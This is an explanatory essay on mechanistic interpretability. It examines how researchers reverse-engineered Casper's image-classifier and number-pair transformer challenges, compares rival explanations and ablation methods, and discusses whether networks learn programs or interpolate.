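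A picture belongs to class 0 if its score lies between −17305 and −7762, and to class 1 otherwise. About 17,000 pictures score above this band and about 14,000 below it, which leaves about 29,000 in class 0. (The summary of the published solution contains a slip and assigns both groups to class 0. The pictures at the two extremes are in class 1.)

The cutoffs only make sense if the picture's pixels run from 0 to 255 and the clue's from 0 to 1. Dividing the picture's pixels and the cutoffs by 255 puts both images on the same scale and makes the cutoffs about −68 and −30. If every pixel of the clue were pure black or pure white, the score would be half the picture's white on the clue's stroke minus half its white elsewhere. Class 0 would then contain the pictures with more white off the stroke than on it, by the equivalent of 61 to 136 fully white pixels.

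This also shows that "similar to a 1" is a loose description of the upper group. A picture with fewer than 61 pixels' worth of white cannot be in the class 0 band, whatever digit it shows, and the formula puts even an all-black picture in class 1. Only about a tenth of MNIST digits are 1s, yet more than a quarter of the pictures are in this group, so it must contain many other digits, presumably thin or faint ones. At the other extreme, a bold 0 has a lot of white around the clue's stroke and little on it. The formula would therefore lead us to expect the 0 that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found at the end of the left arm, though they could not have known this at the time.

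The formula had a match accuracy of 96.2 percent, which is about as high as one could hope for. Even the exact rule would have matched the network on only 95.58 percent of the test pictures, because that is how often the network agreed with Casper's labels.

### The secret rule

In his retrospective, Casper revealed that he had labeled the pictures by their L1 distance from the clue, which is the sum of the absolute differences between each pixel of the picture and the matching pixel of the clue. Pictures at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got the label 0.

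This looks like a different rule from the one Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found, but the two are nearly the same. Take a picture whose pixels lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and a clue whose pixels are all exactly 0 or 1. Where the clue is black, $c=0$ and the difference is $x$. Where it is white, $c=1$ and the difference is $1-x$. One expression covers both cases:

$$|x-c|=c-2x\,(c-\tfrac12)$$

Adding this up over all the pixels gives

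$$\sum_i|x_i-c_i|=\sum_i c_i-2\,s(x)$$

The first term on the right is the amount of white in the clue, which is the same for every picture, so the L1 distance is a constant minus twice the score. A small distance means a high score, a large distance means a low score, and a medium distance means a score within the band.

Suppose a four-pixel clue is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the picture is (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0). The differences are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the distance is 0.8. The score is 0.45 + 0.25 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.6, and the clue has 2 white pixels, so the equation gives the same distance, 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8.

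The same algebra explains why the network contained detectors for the negative of a 1, although Casper's rule did not include the negative. With a black-and-white clue, a pixel's difference from the negative is 1 minus its difference from the clue, so being far from the clue is the same as being close to its negative.

The real clue has grey pixels, so these equations hold only approximately. For a grey clue pixel, the expression overstates the difference by $2x(1-c)$ if the picture's pixel is the darker of the two, and by $2c(1-x)$ if it is the lighter. The error is zero if either pixel is pure black or pure white, and it never exceeds one half. The two rules therefore differ only where the picture and the clue are both grey, which in MNIST mostly means where the edges of their strokes overlap.

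Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had recovered the labeling rule in a different form. Their formula differs from Casper's program but assigns almost the same labels, and Casper accepted it as correct. They would have found little reason in the network's answers to prefer his version, because the two rules disagree on far fewer pictures than the network gets wrong.

### Switching the detectors off

The plots and images strongly suggested how the network worked, but they showed only that certain neurons were active on certain pictures. To find out whether the network depended on those neurons, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had to interfere with it. They sorted the 200 neurons into 48 that detected a 1, 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that appeared to do nothing useful.

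Their first attempt misled them. They set the detectors to zero, reasonably assuming that a neuron which responds only to special patterns is at zero the rest of the time. But when they did this to the detectors for the negative, almost every picture moved to class 1. They then plotted how much each group contributed to the logit difference and found that these neurons rested below zero, so setting them to zero had raised their activity and partly switched them on.

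The description of the resting level seems to conflict with the published list of layers, which has a ReLU between these neurons and the final scores. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so if the list is right, a resting neuron should already contribute zero. Either the list or the description must be inexact, and the published solution does not show which.

The general problem is well known, and recent papers warn about it too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", and its researchers repeated their main experiments with average activations to see whether the choice had affected their results. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives a way to calculate how far a replacement value $v$ moves a neuron. It compares the neuron's activation on the picture at hand with its activation on a contrasting picture. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two and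 $\Delta$ is the second minus the first, the replacement lands at

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where 1 means that nothing has changed, −1 means that the neuron behaves as if it had received the contrasting picture, and 0 is halfway between.

Suppose a detector rests at −2 and rises to 4 on a picture that it detects, so its midpoint is 1. On a picture that it does not detect, setting the detector to 0 gives $\lambda=2(1-0)/6=1/3$, far from the value of 1 that would leave it unchanged. Setting the detector to −2 gives $\lambda=1$ on that picture, but $\lambda=-1$ on a picture that it does detect, which removes the detection completely.

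Heimersheim and Hobbhahn made this second kind of replacement, setting each neuron to its lowest activation on any picture in the dataset. The average would have been a worse choice here because each group detects something in roughly a quarter of the pictures, which pulls its average above the resting level. The minimum suits neurons that rest near the bottom of their range and only rise, but it would be misleading for a neuron that signals something by going down.

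When they used the minimum as the replacement, the network behaved as they had predicted. Switching off either group moved pictures toward class 0. They then used the scores to divide the pictures into those closer to the 1 and those closer to its negative. For pictures closer to the 1, switching off the 48 detectors for the 1 left about 50 percent of the labels unchanged, while switching off the other 31 detectors made almost no difference. For pictures closer to the negative, the two groups' effects were swapped.

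They described 50 percent as random chance, but the network was probably not guessing. If class 0 is its default, it should put every picture in class 0 once the relevant detectors are off. About half the pictures were already in class 0, so about half the labels would stay the same. The result therefore fits the explanation better than guessing would.

### The causal scrubbing test

Heimersheim then tested the whole explanation with causal scrubbing. The score from the formula divides the pictures into three regions. In the low region the detectors for the negative should be active, in the middle region neither group should be, and in the high region the detectors for the 1 should be. This gave him a replacement for each of the 200 neurons:

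- The 121 useless neurons took their activations from any picture at all.
- A detector that should be inactive took its activation from a random picture on which it should also be inactive. For a detector of the 1, this meant any picture from the low or middle region.
- A detector that should be active took its activation from a picture with a similar score.

He varied the allowed difference between scores from 0.01 percent to 10 percent. With all the replacements made at once, the network kept 93 to 94 percent of its original labels, and it fell below 93 percent only when he allowed differences of more than 1 percent.

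This is strong evidence because the replacements scrambled almost everything about a picture except its score. If the network had classified many of the pictures by some other property, such as whether the digit contained a loop, the replacements would usually have scrambled that property too and changed the answers. The test would not have detected the use of a property that rises and falls with the score.

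Heimersheim took the missing 6 percent as behavior the explanation did not cover. Much of it may come from pictures close to a cutoff. The test uses the formula to choose replacements, but the formula disagrees with the network on 3.8 percent of pictures. When the formula puts a picture in the wrong region, the detectors get the wrong kind of activation, and the label may change even if the account of the neurons is correct.

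The explanation also leaves out the first half of the network. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed what the 200 neurons respond to and how the last layer uses them, but not how the two convolutional layers produce something so close to a comparison with one particular image. The causal scrubbing test replaced activations only in the 200-neuron layer, so it did not test how the convolutional layers work.

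### How much work it took

According to StefanHex, each of the two challenges took "two somewhat experienced researchers" about 24 working hours, and Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on the tests and write-ups. The published solutions leave out the wrong turns, so the search was less orderly than the steps above suggest. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found principal component analysis and feature visualization the most useful tools, and said the later tests corrected some slight misconceptions.

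Casper called the result "A Clear Win for MI" (mechanistic interpretability) and considered the causal scrubbing its most compelling evidence. The network had developed a coherent, easily explained solution, although nobody had selected it for that. He did not think the challenge had been too easy, since several other people had contacted him after getting stuck on one or both of the networks.

This deserves some weight, but the solvers were lucky that the rule was so simple. The network had to compute only one number about each picture and check whether it was extreme. Two groups of neurons are enough for that, and more than half of the 200 did nothing. Recognizing ten different digits requires many more features, which may be why Anthropic's researchers could not interpret the hidden neurons of their own MNIST networks. The Transformer Circuits Thread gives one possible reason for such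 failures: superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network that needs only one feature does not need superposition. L1 distance from a nearly black-and-white image happens to be a simple weighted sum of pixels, though Casper did not choose the rule for that convenience.

### The same task in a more readable network

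Researchers later returned to the task with a different kind of network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network whose neurons multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying a ReLU to one. The logit difference of such a network is a sum over pairs of inputs, and standard algebra can rewrite it as

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

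Each $v_i$, called an eigenvector, is a pattern that the researchers can display as an image, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives its strength and sign. They can calculate both from the weights without running the network on any images. In an ordinary digit recognizer of this type, the leading patterns for the digit 5 picked out its top stroke and its bottom segment.

For Casper's task, the researchers found one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest were at or close to zero. The main pattern had one sign on the stroke of the target 1 and the opposite sign around it. Because the result is squared, it is large if a picture matches either part, but if a picture matches both, their contributions partly cancel. This pattern was enough to do the task. The other patterns seemed to reflect quirks of the training pictures, and they disappeared when the researchers regularized the network more strongly,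 which discourages it from fitting such quirks.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula helps explain why one pattern is enough. Their class 0 band has its center at −12533.5 and extends 4771.5 to either side, so a picture belongs to class 1 when

$$(s(x)+12533.5)^2>4771.5^2$$

The whole rule is thus to square one weighted sum and compare the result with a threshold. The constant inside the square also fits the paper's finding that the network generalized poorly without biases (adjustable constants added to its weighted sums).

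Pearce and colleagues describe the rule as high cosine similarity to the target or to its negative, which differs slightly from Casper's description. Cosine similarity ignores overall brightness, so a very faint copy of the clue would count as a perfect match even though its L1 distance from the clue would be large. They note that the earlier solution needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for, and that theirs needs neither. But their method does not work on Casper's original network, so it would not have helped someone who had to explain that network. They also knew the rule before they began, so this is again a chosen task, and it is not yet known whether someone who did not know the rule would have recognized it from the pattern.

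## Second worked case: a transformer on pairs of numbers

Casper's other network takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, and outputs 0 or 1. It closely resembles the modular addition transformer because Casper reused much of Nanda's code to train it, but it has eight attention heads instead of four and 1,024 MLP neurons instead of 512. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had an explanation of the network by the end of May 2023, a few weeks after they solved the image network. They did not recover the rule used to label its training data, and argued that the network had never learned that rule.

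Casper trained the network on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The network labels 98.6 percent of all pairs correctly and gets about 180 wrong. Casper's own figure of 97.27 percent covers only the pairs he held back. The two figures are consistent if the network is almost perfect on its training half and makes nearly all of its mistakes on the held-back pairs.

### The secret rule

Casper revealed the rule in his retrospective. It computes a total *z* for each pair:

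$$z=\big(\lfloor x^{1.5}\rfloor \bmod 8\big)-5\;+\;3\,[\,x^2<200\sqrt y\,]\;-\;2\,[\,y^2<600\sqrt x\,]$$

The first term is the remainder when $x^{1.5}$, rounded down, is divided by 8. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the total is below −3 and *x* + *y* is less than 133, the program adds another 5.5. The label is 1 if the final total is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

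For *x* = 30, $30^{1.5}$ is about 164.3, which rounds down to 164 and leaves a remainder of 4, so the total starts at 4 − 5 = −1. The −2 condition holds for every *y* up to 57 and lowers the total to −3. That is not below −3, so the extra 5.5 does not apply. The +3 condition is 900 < 200√*y*, which requires √*y* to exceed 4.5. It fails at *y* = 20, where √*y* is about 4.47, and holds at *y* = 21, where √*y* is about 4.58. The total therefore jumps from −3 to 0, and the label changes from 0 to 1. From *y* = 58 on, the −2 condition fails, so the total rises to 2 and the label stays at 1.

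The remainder depends only on *x*, so it gives every row of the table its own starting value. Neighboring rows can look completely different as a result:

| *x* | $x^{1.5}$, rounded down | Remainder | Starting value | Labels along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 164 | 4 | −1 | 0 up to *y* = 20, then 1 |
| 35 | 207 | 7 | 2 | all 1 |
| 36 | 216 | 0 | −5 | 1 from *y* = 42 to 59, otherwise 0 |
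| 37 | 225 | 1 | −4 | all 0 |

In a picture of the labels with one line of pixels per row, these differences appear as horizontal stripes. The stripes are irregular because $x^{1.5}$ grows faster as *x* increases. Around *x* = 28 it grows by about 8 per row, which barely changes the remainder, so all six rows from 26 to 31 have a remainder of 4. Around *x* = 100 it grows by about 15 per row, so the remainder drops by one with each row and the stripes are thin.

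Within a row, the label changes only where one of the three inequalities starts or stops holding. *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (Goldstein, 2023) lists six patterns that cover every row: all 0, all 1, a single switch in either direction, a run of 1s between 0s, and a run of 0s between 1s. The whole table contains only about 90 switches, and 43 of its 113 rows have none. The rule is therefore much simpler for a network than it looks in the formula. Giving each row its most common label, without using *y*, would be right for about 85 percent of pairs.

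### Freezing the attention

As in the modular addition transformer, the network gives its answer at a third symbol, which is the same for every input, so any information about *x* and *y* must reach that position through attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried to find out what each head attends to.

They saw no obvious pattern. They then froze the attention by setting the proportions in which each head copies from the three positions to their averages over all pairs. The frozen network gave the same answer as the original on 92.9 percent of pairs and the correct answer on 92.7 percent. They concluded that attention did little beyond copying the two numbers across, and did most of their analysis on the frozen version.

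Freezing makes the network far easier to analyze. Each head multiplies the embedding of *x* by its own weights and adds a fixed share of the result to the stream, and it does the same for *y*. Adding up the eight heads gives one vector $u_x$ for each possible first number and one vector $v_y$ for each possible second number, so the stream after attention is simply

$$r(x,y)=k+u_x+v_y$$

where *k* is the same for every pair. All of these vectors have 128 numbers, and a solver can calculate them from the weights and the eight sets of average proportions.

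Freezing did more damage than is apparent from the 92.9 percent figure. It changed the answer on about 900 pairs, five times as many as the original network gets wrong. Using *x* alone gives 85 percent, and the frozen network loses more than two-fifths of the original's improvement over that baseline.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the variation in attention was probably noise that the rest of the network had learned to correct for. If so, the frozen network should make errors mainly on pairs that were already close calls, and a plot of its errors seemed to show this. They did not consider the plot conclusive, and it is fairly weak evidence, since almost any small disturbance would affect the close calls first. Rick Goldstein, who later proposed a different account of the same network, did find patterns in the attention.

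### Two filters and an AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn plotted the vectors in the stream just after attention, using principal component analysis to reduce them to two dimensions, as they had with the image network's activations. They were surprised to find the two classes already well separated. The class 1 pairs filled a corner of the plot bounded by two nearly straight lines. Predicting class 1 for every point inside that corner matched 97.4 percent of the original network's answers and 97.9 percent of the frozen network's.

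Each side of the corner corresponds to a direction in the 128-dimensional stream. The two directions, called α and β, are treated as filters. A pair passes a filter if its vector's component along that direction is large enough, and it is in class 1 if it passes both filters.

In the frozen network, the position along α is a sum of a number that depends on *x*, a number that depends on *y* and a constant. The same is true of β. The 128 numbers in each vector $u_x$ therefore reduce to two, $a_x$ for filter α and $c_x$ for filter β, and those in each $v_y$ reduce to $b_y$ and $d_y$. The network's answer is 1 roughly when

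$$a_x+b_y>s\quad\text{and}\quad c_x+d_y>t$$

with *s* and *t* as the two thresholds. The whole explanation fits in four lists of 114 numbers, one entry for each symbol the network can read, plus the thresholds.

In an invented example of how such lists can store a row, both thresholds are zero, $b_y=y$ and $d_y=-y$. For row 36, $a_{36}=-41.5$ and $c_{36}=59.5$. The pair passes filter α from *y* = 42 on and filter β up to *y* = 59, so it passes both exactly where the rule's label is 1. For row 37, $a_{37}=-200$ makes every pair fail. Each row's two numbers put its switches in the right places, and no entry in the lists represents $x^{1.5}$ or a remainder.

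Lists like these could match the secret rule on 99.7 percent of pairs, which is better than the network does. They can store every row except the nine in which a run of 0s separates two runs of 1s, and slight errors in those nine rows give the wrong answer for about 40 pairs. The network's actual lists are much more jagged than those in the example. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw some order in them, such as a tendency for larger values of *y* to help a pair pass filter β, but they had no formula for the entries.

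The MLP's job is to compute the AND. The network's last matrix can only draw one straight boundary through the stream, which is not enough to cut out a corner. Two ReLU neurons would solve the problem. If *f* and *g* are a pair's positions along α and β, then

$$\varepsilon-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-f)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-g)$$

is positive, for a tiny positive ε, only if neither position falls noticeably short of its threshold. The real network spreads this work over many neurons, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that its effect was similar, and after the MLP a single straight boundary separated the classes. They did not consider this an impressive feat for an MLP. Goldstein later measured how well one straight boundary does before the MLP, using all 128 dimensions, and it matched only 85.2 percent of the network's answers. This supports the claim that the MLP does something necessary, even if it is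 simple.

### Testing the explanation

The four lists, combined with the AND, reproduced 97.9 percent of the frozen network's answers but only 91.5 percent of the original's. Nearly all of the gap comes from freezing the attention.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also added random vectors to the stream after attention and checked whether the label changed when a point crossed one of the two lines in their plot. It did for small additions, but large ones soon broke the pattern. They thought this was reasonable, because large additions produce activity that the network never has in normal use. In another test, they picked pairs with equal values on one filter and confirmed that these lay on a straight line in the plot. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter values are coordinates in the plot.

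Their causal scrubbing test was more demanding. It covers the path from the stream after attention to the answer, and breaks the explanation into claims that each permit a replacement:

- If only α and β matter, the stream's other 126 directions can take their values from any random pair.
- If only passing or failing a filter matters, a pair's value on that filter can come from any pair on the same side of the threshold.
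- If the network combines the filters with an AND, then once a pair fails one filter, its value on the other can come from pairs that pass or fail.

The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Replacement | Original network | Frozen attention |
|---|---|---|
| All directions except two | 97.1 | 91.2 |
| All directions except three | 99.3 | 92.6 |
| All except two, and filter values from the same side | 94.1 | 89.1 |
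| Everything the explanation permits | 94.1 | 88.8 |
| Stated maximum | 98.6 | 92.9 |

Treating the filters as pass or fail lost two or three points, and ignoring a third direction lost one or two. The AND claim added almost nothing to these losses. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn put the total loss at around 4 percent for both versions and called the results strong support.

The 99.3 in the table is higher than the maximum they give for that column. They describe the figures as the share of correct labels, but the original network labels only 98.6 percent correctly. Random replacements would have had to fix about half of its mistakes, which is hard to believe. However, the summary of their solution describes the measure as the share of labels that match the unaltered network's. On that measure the maximum is 100, so 99.3 is unremarkable. That measure would also explain why the maximum for the frozen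 version is 92.9, its agreement with the original network, and not 92.7, its share of correct labels. If they did use that measure, the full set of replacements lowered the original network's score by about 6 points instead of 4.

That is still a good result for the second half of the network, but the second half is the easy part. By the time the stream reaches the MLP, each pair already has its two filter values, and the MLP only has to compare them with thresholds. The information about which pairs belong to which class comes from the embeddings and the attention, and causal scrubbing did not test how they produce the filter values. The evidence for that step is the 91.5 percent match, compared with about 85 percent achievable from *x* alone.

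### Mistakes along the curves

Casper was impressed with the solution but wanted to know why the network's mistakes all seemed to lie near the curved boundaries in the picture. The network had learned the irregular stripes very well, even though they come from the term in the rule that looks most complicated.

Each number is a separate symbol with its own embedding, and the inputs don't encode that 36 comes after 35. A sharp change between two rows should therefore be no harder to learn than a gradual one. Each row also has about 56 pairs in the training half, enough to show whether it is mostly 0s, mostly 1s or a mixture. But the training pairs only narrow down the exact place where the label switches to a gap between two known labels. In row 30, for example, if the pairs with *y* from 19 to 22 are all missing from the training half, the switch could be anywhere among them.

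We can estimate how many mistakes this would cause. Suppose somebody has the correct labels for a random half of the pairs and fills in each missing label by copying the nearest known one in the same row. On average, they will make about two-thirds of a mistake per switch, or roughly 60 in the whole table, all of them next to a switch. The network makes three times as many. So learning each row separately and guessing between known labels is more than enough to reach the network's accuracy, and it produces mistakes in roughly the same places as the network's.

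This explanation does not settle Casper's question, though. It also predicts mistakes along the rule's straight boundary, where *x* + *y* reaches 133. If the network really makes none there, something else must be affecting where it makes mistakes.

Goldstein suspected, more specifically, that the network had failed to learn how to count in *y*, so that the part of its activity representing *y* did not rise steadily from 0 to 112. To test this, he set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it followed the secret rule perfectly, then added random noise to its representation of *y*. Errors again appeared near the boundaries. Many looked similar to those of Casper's network, but one region did not, and he called the comparison unscientific. The test also does little to single out his explanation, because any imprecision about *y* would cause errors near the boundaries.

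### Solved with an asterisk

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn put an asterisk after "solved" in the first sentence of their write-up because they had not found the labeling rule, and Casper accepted the solution with that caveat. Both sides agreed that the network had memorized its training pairs in a compressed form and interpolated between them, labeling new pairs by their similarity to known ones. They disagreed about what this implied for mechanistic interpretability.

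The solvers did not mind that they had not found the rule, because they wanted to know what the network does and had found out most of that. If the network does not contain the rule, no method of reading weights could be expected to find it. They added that knowing the rule would probably not help anyone predict the network's behavior.

The last point is wrong by their own numbers. Casper's secret rule agrees with the network on 98.6 percent of pairs, while their four lists agree with it on 91.5 percent. Anyone predicting the network's answers without running it would do much better with the rule. But the rule can't explain how the network gets its answers, or predict which 180 pairs the network gets wrong.

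Their argument that the rule is not in the weights is more convincing, but somebody might still be able to work out the rule from Casper's picture of the correct labels. Parts of the rule are fairly visible there. From row 23 to row 34, the label switches from 0 to 1 at *y* = 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24, 27, 30 and 34. A person who plotted those numbers could find that they follow the curve $y=x^4/40{,}000$, which is the +3 condition in another form. The remainder term would be far harder to guess from the stripes, and some details cannot be recovered even from a perfect set of labels. For example, the 5.5 in Casper's program could be any number from 5 up to but not including 6 without changing any label.

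### Programs or interpolation

Casper thought the result counted against some of the reasons for optimism about mechanistic interpretability. One is the belief that neural networks do program induction, which means finding a short program that generates the data. Casper suspected that cherry-picking had encouraged this belief. If networks usually interpolate, most contain no short program to find. He cited the difficulty of interpreting real networks as evidence, along with neural tangent kernel theory, in which very wide networks behave like a method that compares each new case with the training examples.

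The modular addition network has nearly the same design as this one and also works on 113 × 113 pairs. According to Nanda and colleagues, it too began by memorizing. It quickly became perfect on the training pairs while doing badly on the rest, and became nearly perfect on all of them only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking. It did not happen without regularization, in this case a penalty on large weights that discourages memorizing.

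Interpolation works much better on Casper's table than on modular addition. In modular addition, moving one step along a row always changes the answer, so copying a neighboring pair's label is always wrong. In Casper's table, copying a neighbor is nearly always right. Casper wanted to avoid an overly simple rule, and the one he chose is complicated to write down, but he inadvertently made it easy to approximate by storing a couple of numbers per row. For a network, this is probably easier than learning to compute $x^{1.5}$ and take a remainder.

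This limits what the case can show about networks in general. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) deliberately designed a task to prevent the network from relying on similar examples. The network had to predict how a row of 0s and 1s changes over time, when each cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centered on it are 1. Gray hid the result for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by ignoring the network's predictions wherever that pattern occurred. Changing any single cell in a pattern flips the result, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite result. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must fail on this task.

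A two-layer transformer could nevertheless find the missing result. It was trained to predict four steps in a row, so a wrong prediction for the hidden pattern caused errors in later predictions that counted in training. At first it succeeded in only 8 of 80 runs. When Gray trained it for longer on the patterns it had failed to learn, it succeeded in 47 of 60. Networks with the same design that were trained to predict only one step, on a more complicated rule, never succeeded. Transformers can therefore learn a rule that interpolation would miss, but only unreliably, and only if the training data provides some way to find it.

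Transformers that still work on inputs longer than those they were trained on often implement short programs too, according to *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). None of this contradicts Casper's reading of his own network, but it suggests that whether a network contains a program depends heavily on the task and the training, so neither his example nor the modular addition network is a good guide to the typical case.

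Casper also worried about microscope AI, the idea that people could train a network on a problem they do not understand and then learn something new about the world by studying the network's internals. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn understood his network fairly well but could not write down the rule that had produced its training data. A scientist in their position would know how the network makes its predictions but might be no closer to a theory of the subject.

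A more recent case turned out better. *Life Sciences*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its work in biology, describes a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on patterns in the lengths of DNA fragments. They built a much simpler classifier based on these patterns, and it also worked on a separate group of people. Goodfire hopes biologists will increasingly learn from studying models this way.

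The result shows that understanding a network can lead to knowledge that is useful outside it. But the researchers were looking for a signal that predicts the disease, which is much easier to extract than the process that generated the data. Casper's network would have passed such a test, since anyone who studied its two filters could have learned that the label depends mostly on *x*.

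## Rival explanations of one network

Rick Goldstein, who posts on the forum LessWrong as RGRGRG, spent about a month on Casper's number-pair network in 2023 and reached a different explanation from Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's, which described two filters and an AND. His post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, describes neurons that each mark part of a row of the table as 0 or 1. At first he suspected that the earlier explanation might be mostly wrong, and he continued to think that some of it could be. Casper found the new explanation compelling too, and offered to donate another $500 to charity. Nobody has a known correct mechanism to check the two explanations against, so they can be judged only on the evidence for each.

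### Painting the rows

Every row of Casper's table follows one of six patterns, so anyone who knew each row's pattern and where it switches could fill in the table. Goldstein thinks the network does roughly this, with four main kinds of neuron. Left-0 neurons push the answer toward 0 over a stretch at the left end of a row, and right-0 neurons do the same at the right end. Right-1 neurons push toward 1 at the right end, and all-1 neurons push toward 1 along the whole row. The network adds up these contributions and answers 1 if the total is positive.

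Row 44 needs three of the four. Under Casper's rule its label is 1 up to *y* = 63, then 0 up to 93, then 1 again. Goldstein's recipe for such a row, with simplified sizes, is:

| Contribution | *y* = 0 to 63 | *y* = 64 to 93 | *y* = 94 to 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Right-0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Right-1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | +1 |

In a real network, the right-0 neuron might compute something like *y* − 63.5 in this row, so its contribution would start small and grow toward the right.

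As evidence, Goldstein picked one neuron of each of the four kinds from the network's 1,024, added up their contributions and discarded everything else. The sign of the total matched the network's answer on 98.7 percent of pairs. Most of the other strongly active neurons looked like one of these kinds, and a small fifth group pushed toward 1 at the left.

The 98.7 percent is less impressive than it looks. Casper had already published the secret rule, and Goldstein drew its boundaries over his plots of each neuron. Goldstein also chose the four neurons deliberately, from more than 45 billion possible sets of four among the 1,024. He took their activations from the running network, so the figure does not test any account of how the neurons come to be active where they are. It should be compared with the 97.4 percent that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn got by drawing a corner around the class 1 pairs,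 rather than the 91.5 percent they got from their four lists of numbers. By Goldstein's own description, the four neurons make a mess on rows with two switches. Repeatedly drawing one neuron at random from each group would show how much of the match came from picking good examples.

### Does attention matter?

The two accounts conflict most clearly over attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn froze all eight heads and concluded that attention did little beyond copying the two numbers. Goldstein got the same 92.9 percent match, then left individual heads free. With only head 2 free, the network kept 97.1 percent of its answers, and with only head 4 free it kept 95.4 percent. No other single head raised the figure above 93.3 percent. With heads 2 and 4 both free it kept 98.9 percent, so these two heads account for all but about 140 of the roughly 900 answers that freezing all eight changes.

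Attention therefore matters, at least in two heads, but the result does not show what it does. Its variation could still be noise that the network corrects for, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspected, since freezing such noise could also change answers. Goldstein thinks the two heads carry information about *y*. Seven of the eight heads attend more to the position of *x* than to that of *y*, and head 2 is the exception. He also trained a simple classifier to read the two numbers from the residual stream after attention. It recovered *x* every time but *y* only 78 percent of the time, so he thinks the network passes *x* along accurately and *y* somewhat imprecisely, and therefore misplaces some of the switches.

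A resample-ablation could distinguish between these views. For each pair, a researcher would give heads 2 and 4 the attention proportions from another pair with the same *y* and, separately, from a pair with the same *x* but a different *y*. If the heads carry *y*, the first replacement should harm the network's performance only a little, and the second should harm it a lot. If the variation is noise that the network corrects for, both should harm performance.

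### The same neurons described twice

On the MLP, the two accounts are much closer than they sound. With the filter values written out for each *x* and *y*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's AND is:

$$\varepsilon-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-a_x-b_y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-c_x-d_y)$$

If $b_y$ rises along the row, the first ReLU is active at the left end and pushes toward 0, so it is a left-0 neuron. If $d_y$ falls along the row, the second is a right-0 neuron. The constant ε acts as an all-1 neuron. So three of Goldstein's four kinds of neuron describe the same two filters and AND, but neuron by neuron instead of as directions in the residual stream.

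The right-1 neurons are the important addition because they can produce row 44 and the eight other rows that two steadily rising or falling filters cannot. The simplest check is whether the network outputs 1 at the far right of row 44. If it does, the next step is to replace the right-1 neurons' activity with their activity on pairs where they are inactive. If Goldstein is right, the last run of 1s should disappear. It would also help to plot the roughly 280 answers that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered when they kept a third direction in the stream, since that direction may feed the right-1 neurons.

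The accounts also differ over interpolation. Casper contrasted labeling by interpolation with developing a coherent algorithm. In a comment under his post, Goldstein suggested that the network might do both by following the row-painting procedure but estimating each switch from nearby training pairs. This fits the network's mistakes. It makes none in rows without a switch and some in rows with one, and it tends to make more in rows with two.

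This is probably the best reading of the evidence so far, but it only partly answers Casper's complaint. Row painting is still a compressed table, and someone who learned it would not know that the rule involves $x^{1.5}$. Goldstein looked for signs that the network had learned more. He found that along the line *x* + *y* = 133, one of the boundaries in Casper's rule, the contributions of *x* and *y* to a right-0 neuron add up to roughly the same number. But a neuron becomes active where its input crosses a threshold, so its input must be near that threshold at every correctly placed switch, however the network learned the placement. The roughly constant sum is therefore evidence for row painting but not for the inequality. Goldstein suggested training the network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the contributions become smoother.

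### How many explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues argue that nobody should expect only one explanation of a network to pass every test. They tried the field's two main strategies on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The first strategy finds a circuit, meaning a subset of the network that reproduces its behavior on its own, and then works out what each neuron in it represents. An XOR network with six hidden neurons contained 85 such circuits. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, in which every neuron stands for some logic gate, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

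The second strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons whose activity matches its steps, testing each match by swapping activity between inputs. The researchers tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where one or the other matched perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained the networks on a variety of logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

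These counts are high partly because the tests are weak. A circuit passes if it works after the researcher deletes everything else, so an explanation can omit parts that the full network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Each node works alone, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves two equally small but incomplete explanations. Intervening on single nodes in the intact network rules out both. Setting A to 0 leaves the output correct because of B, whereas the output would always be 0 if the network used only A. Setting B to 0 likewise leaves the output correct because of A. Only the explanation that includes both nodes predicts both results.

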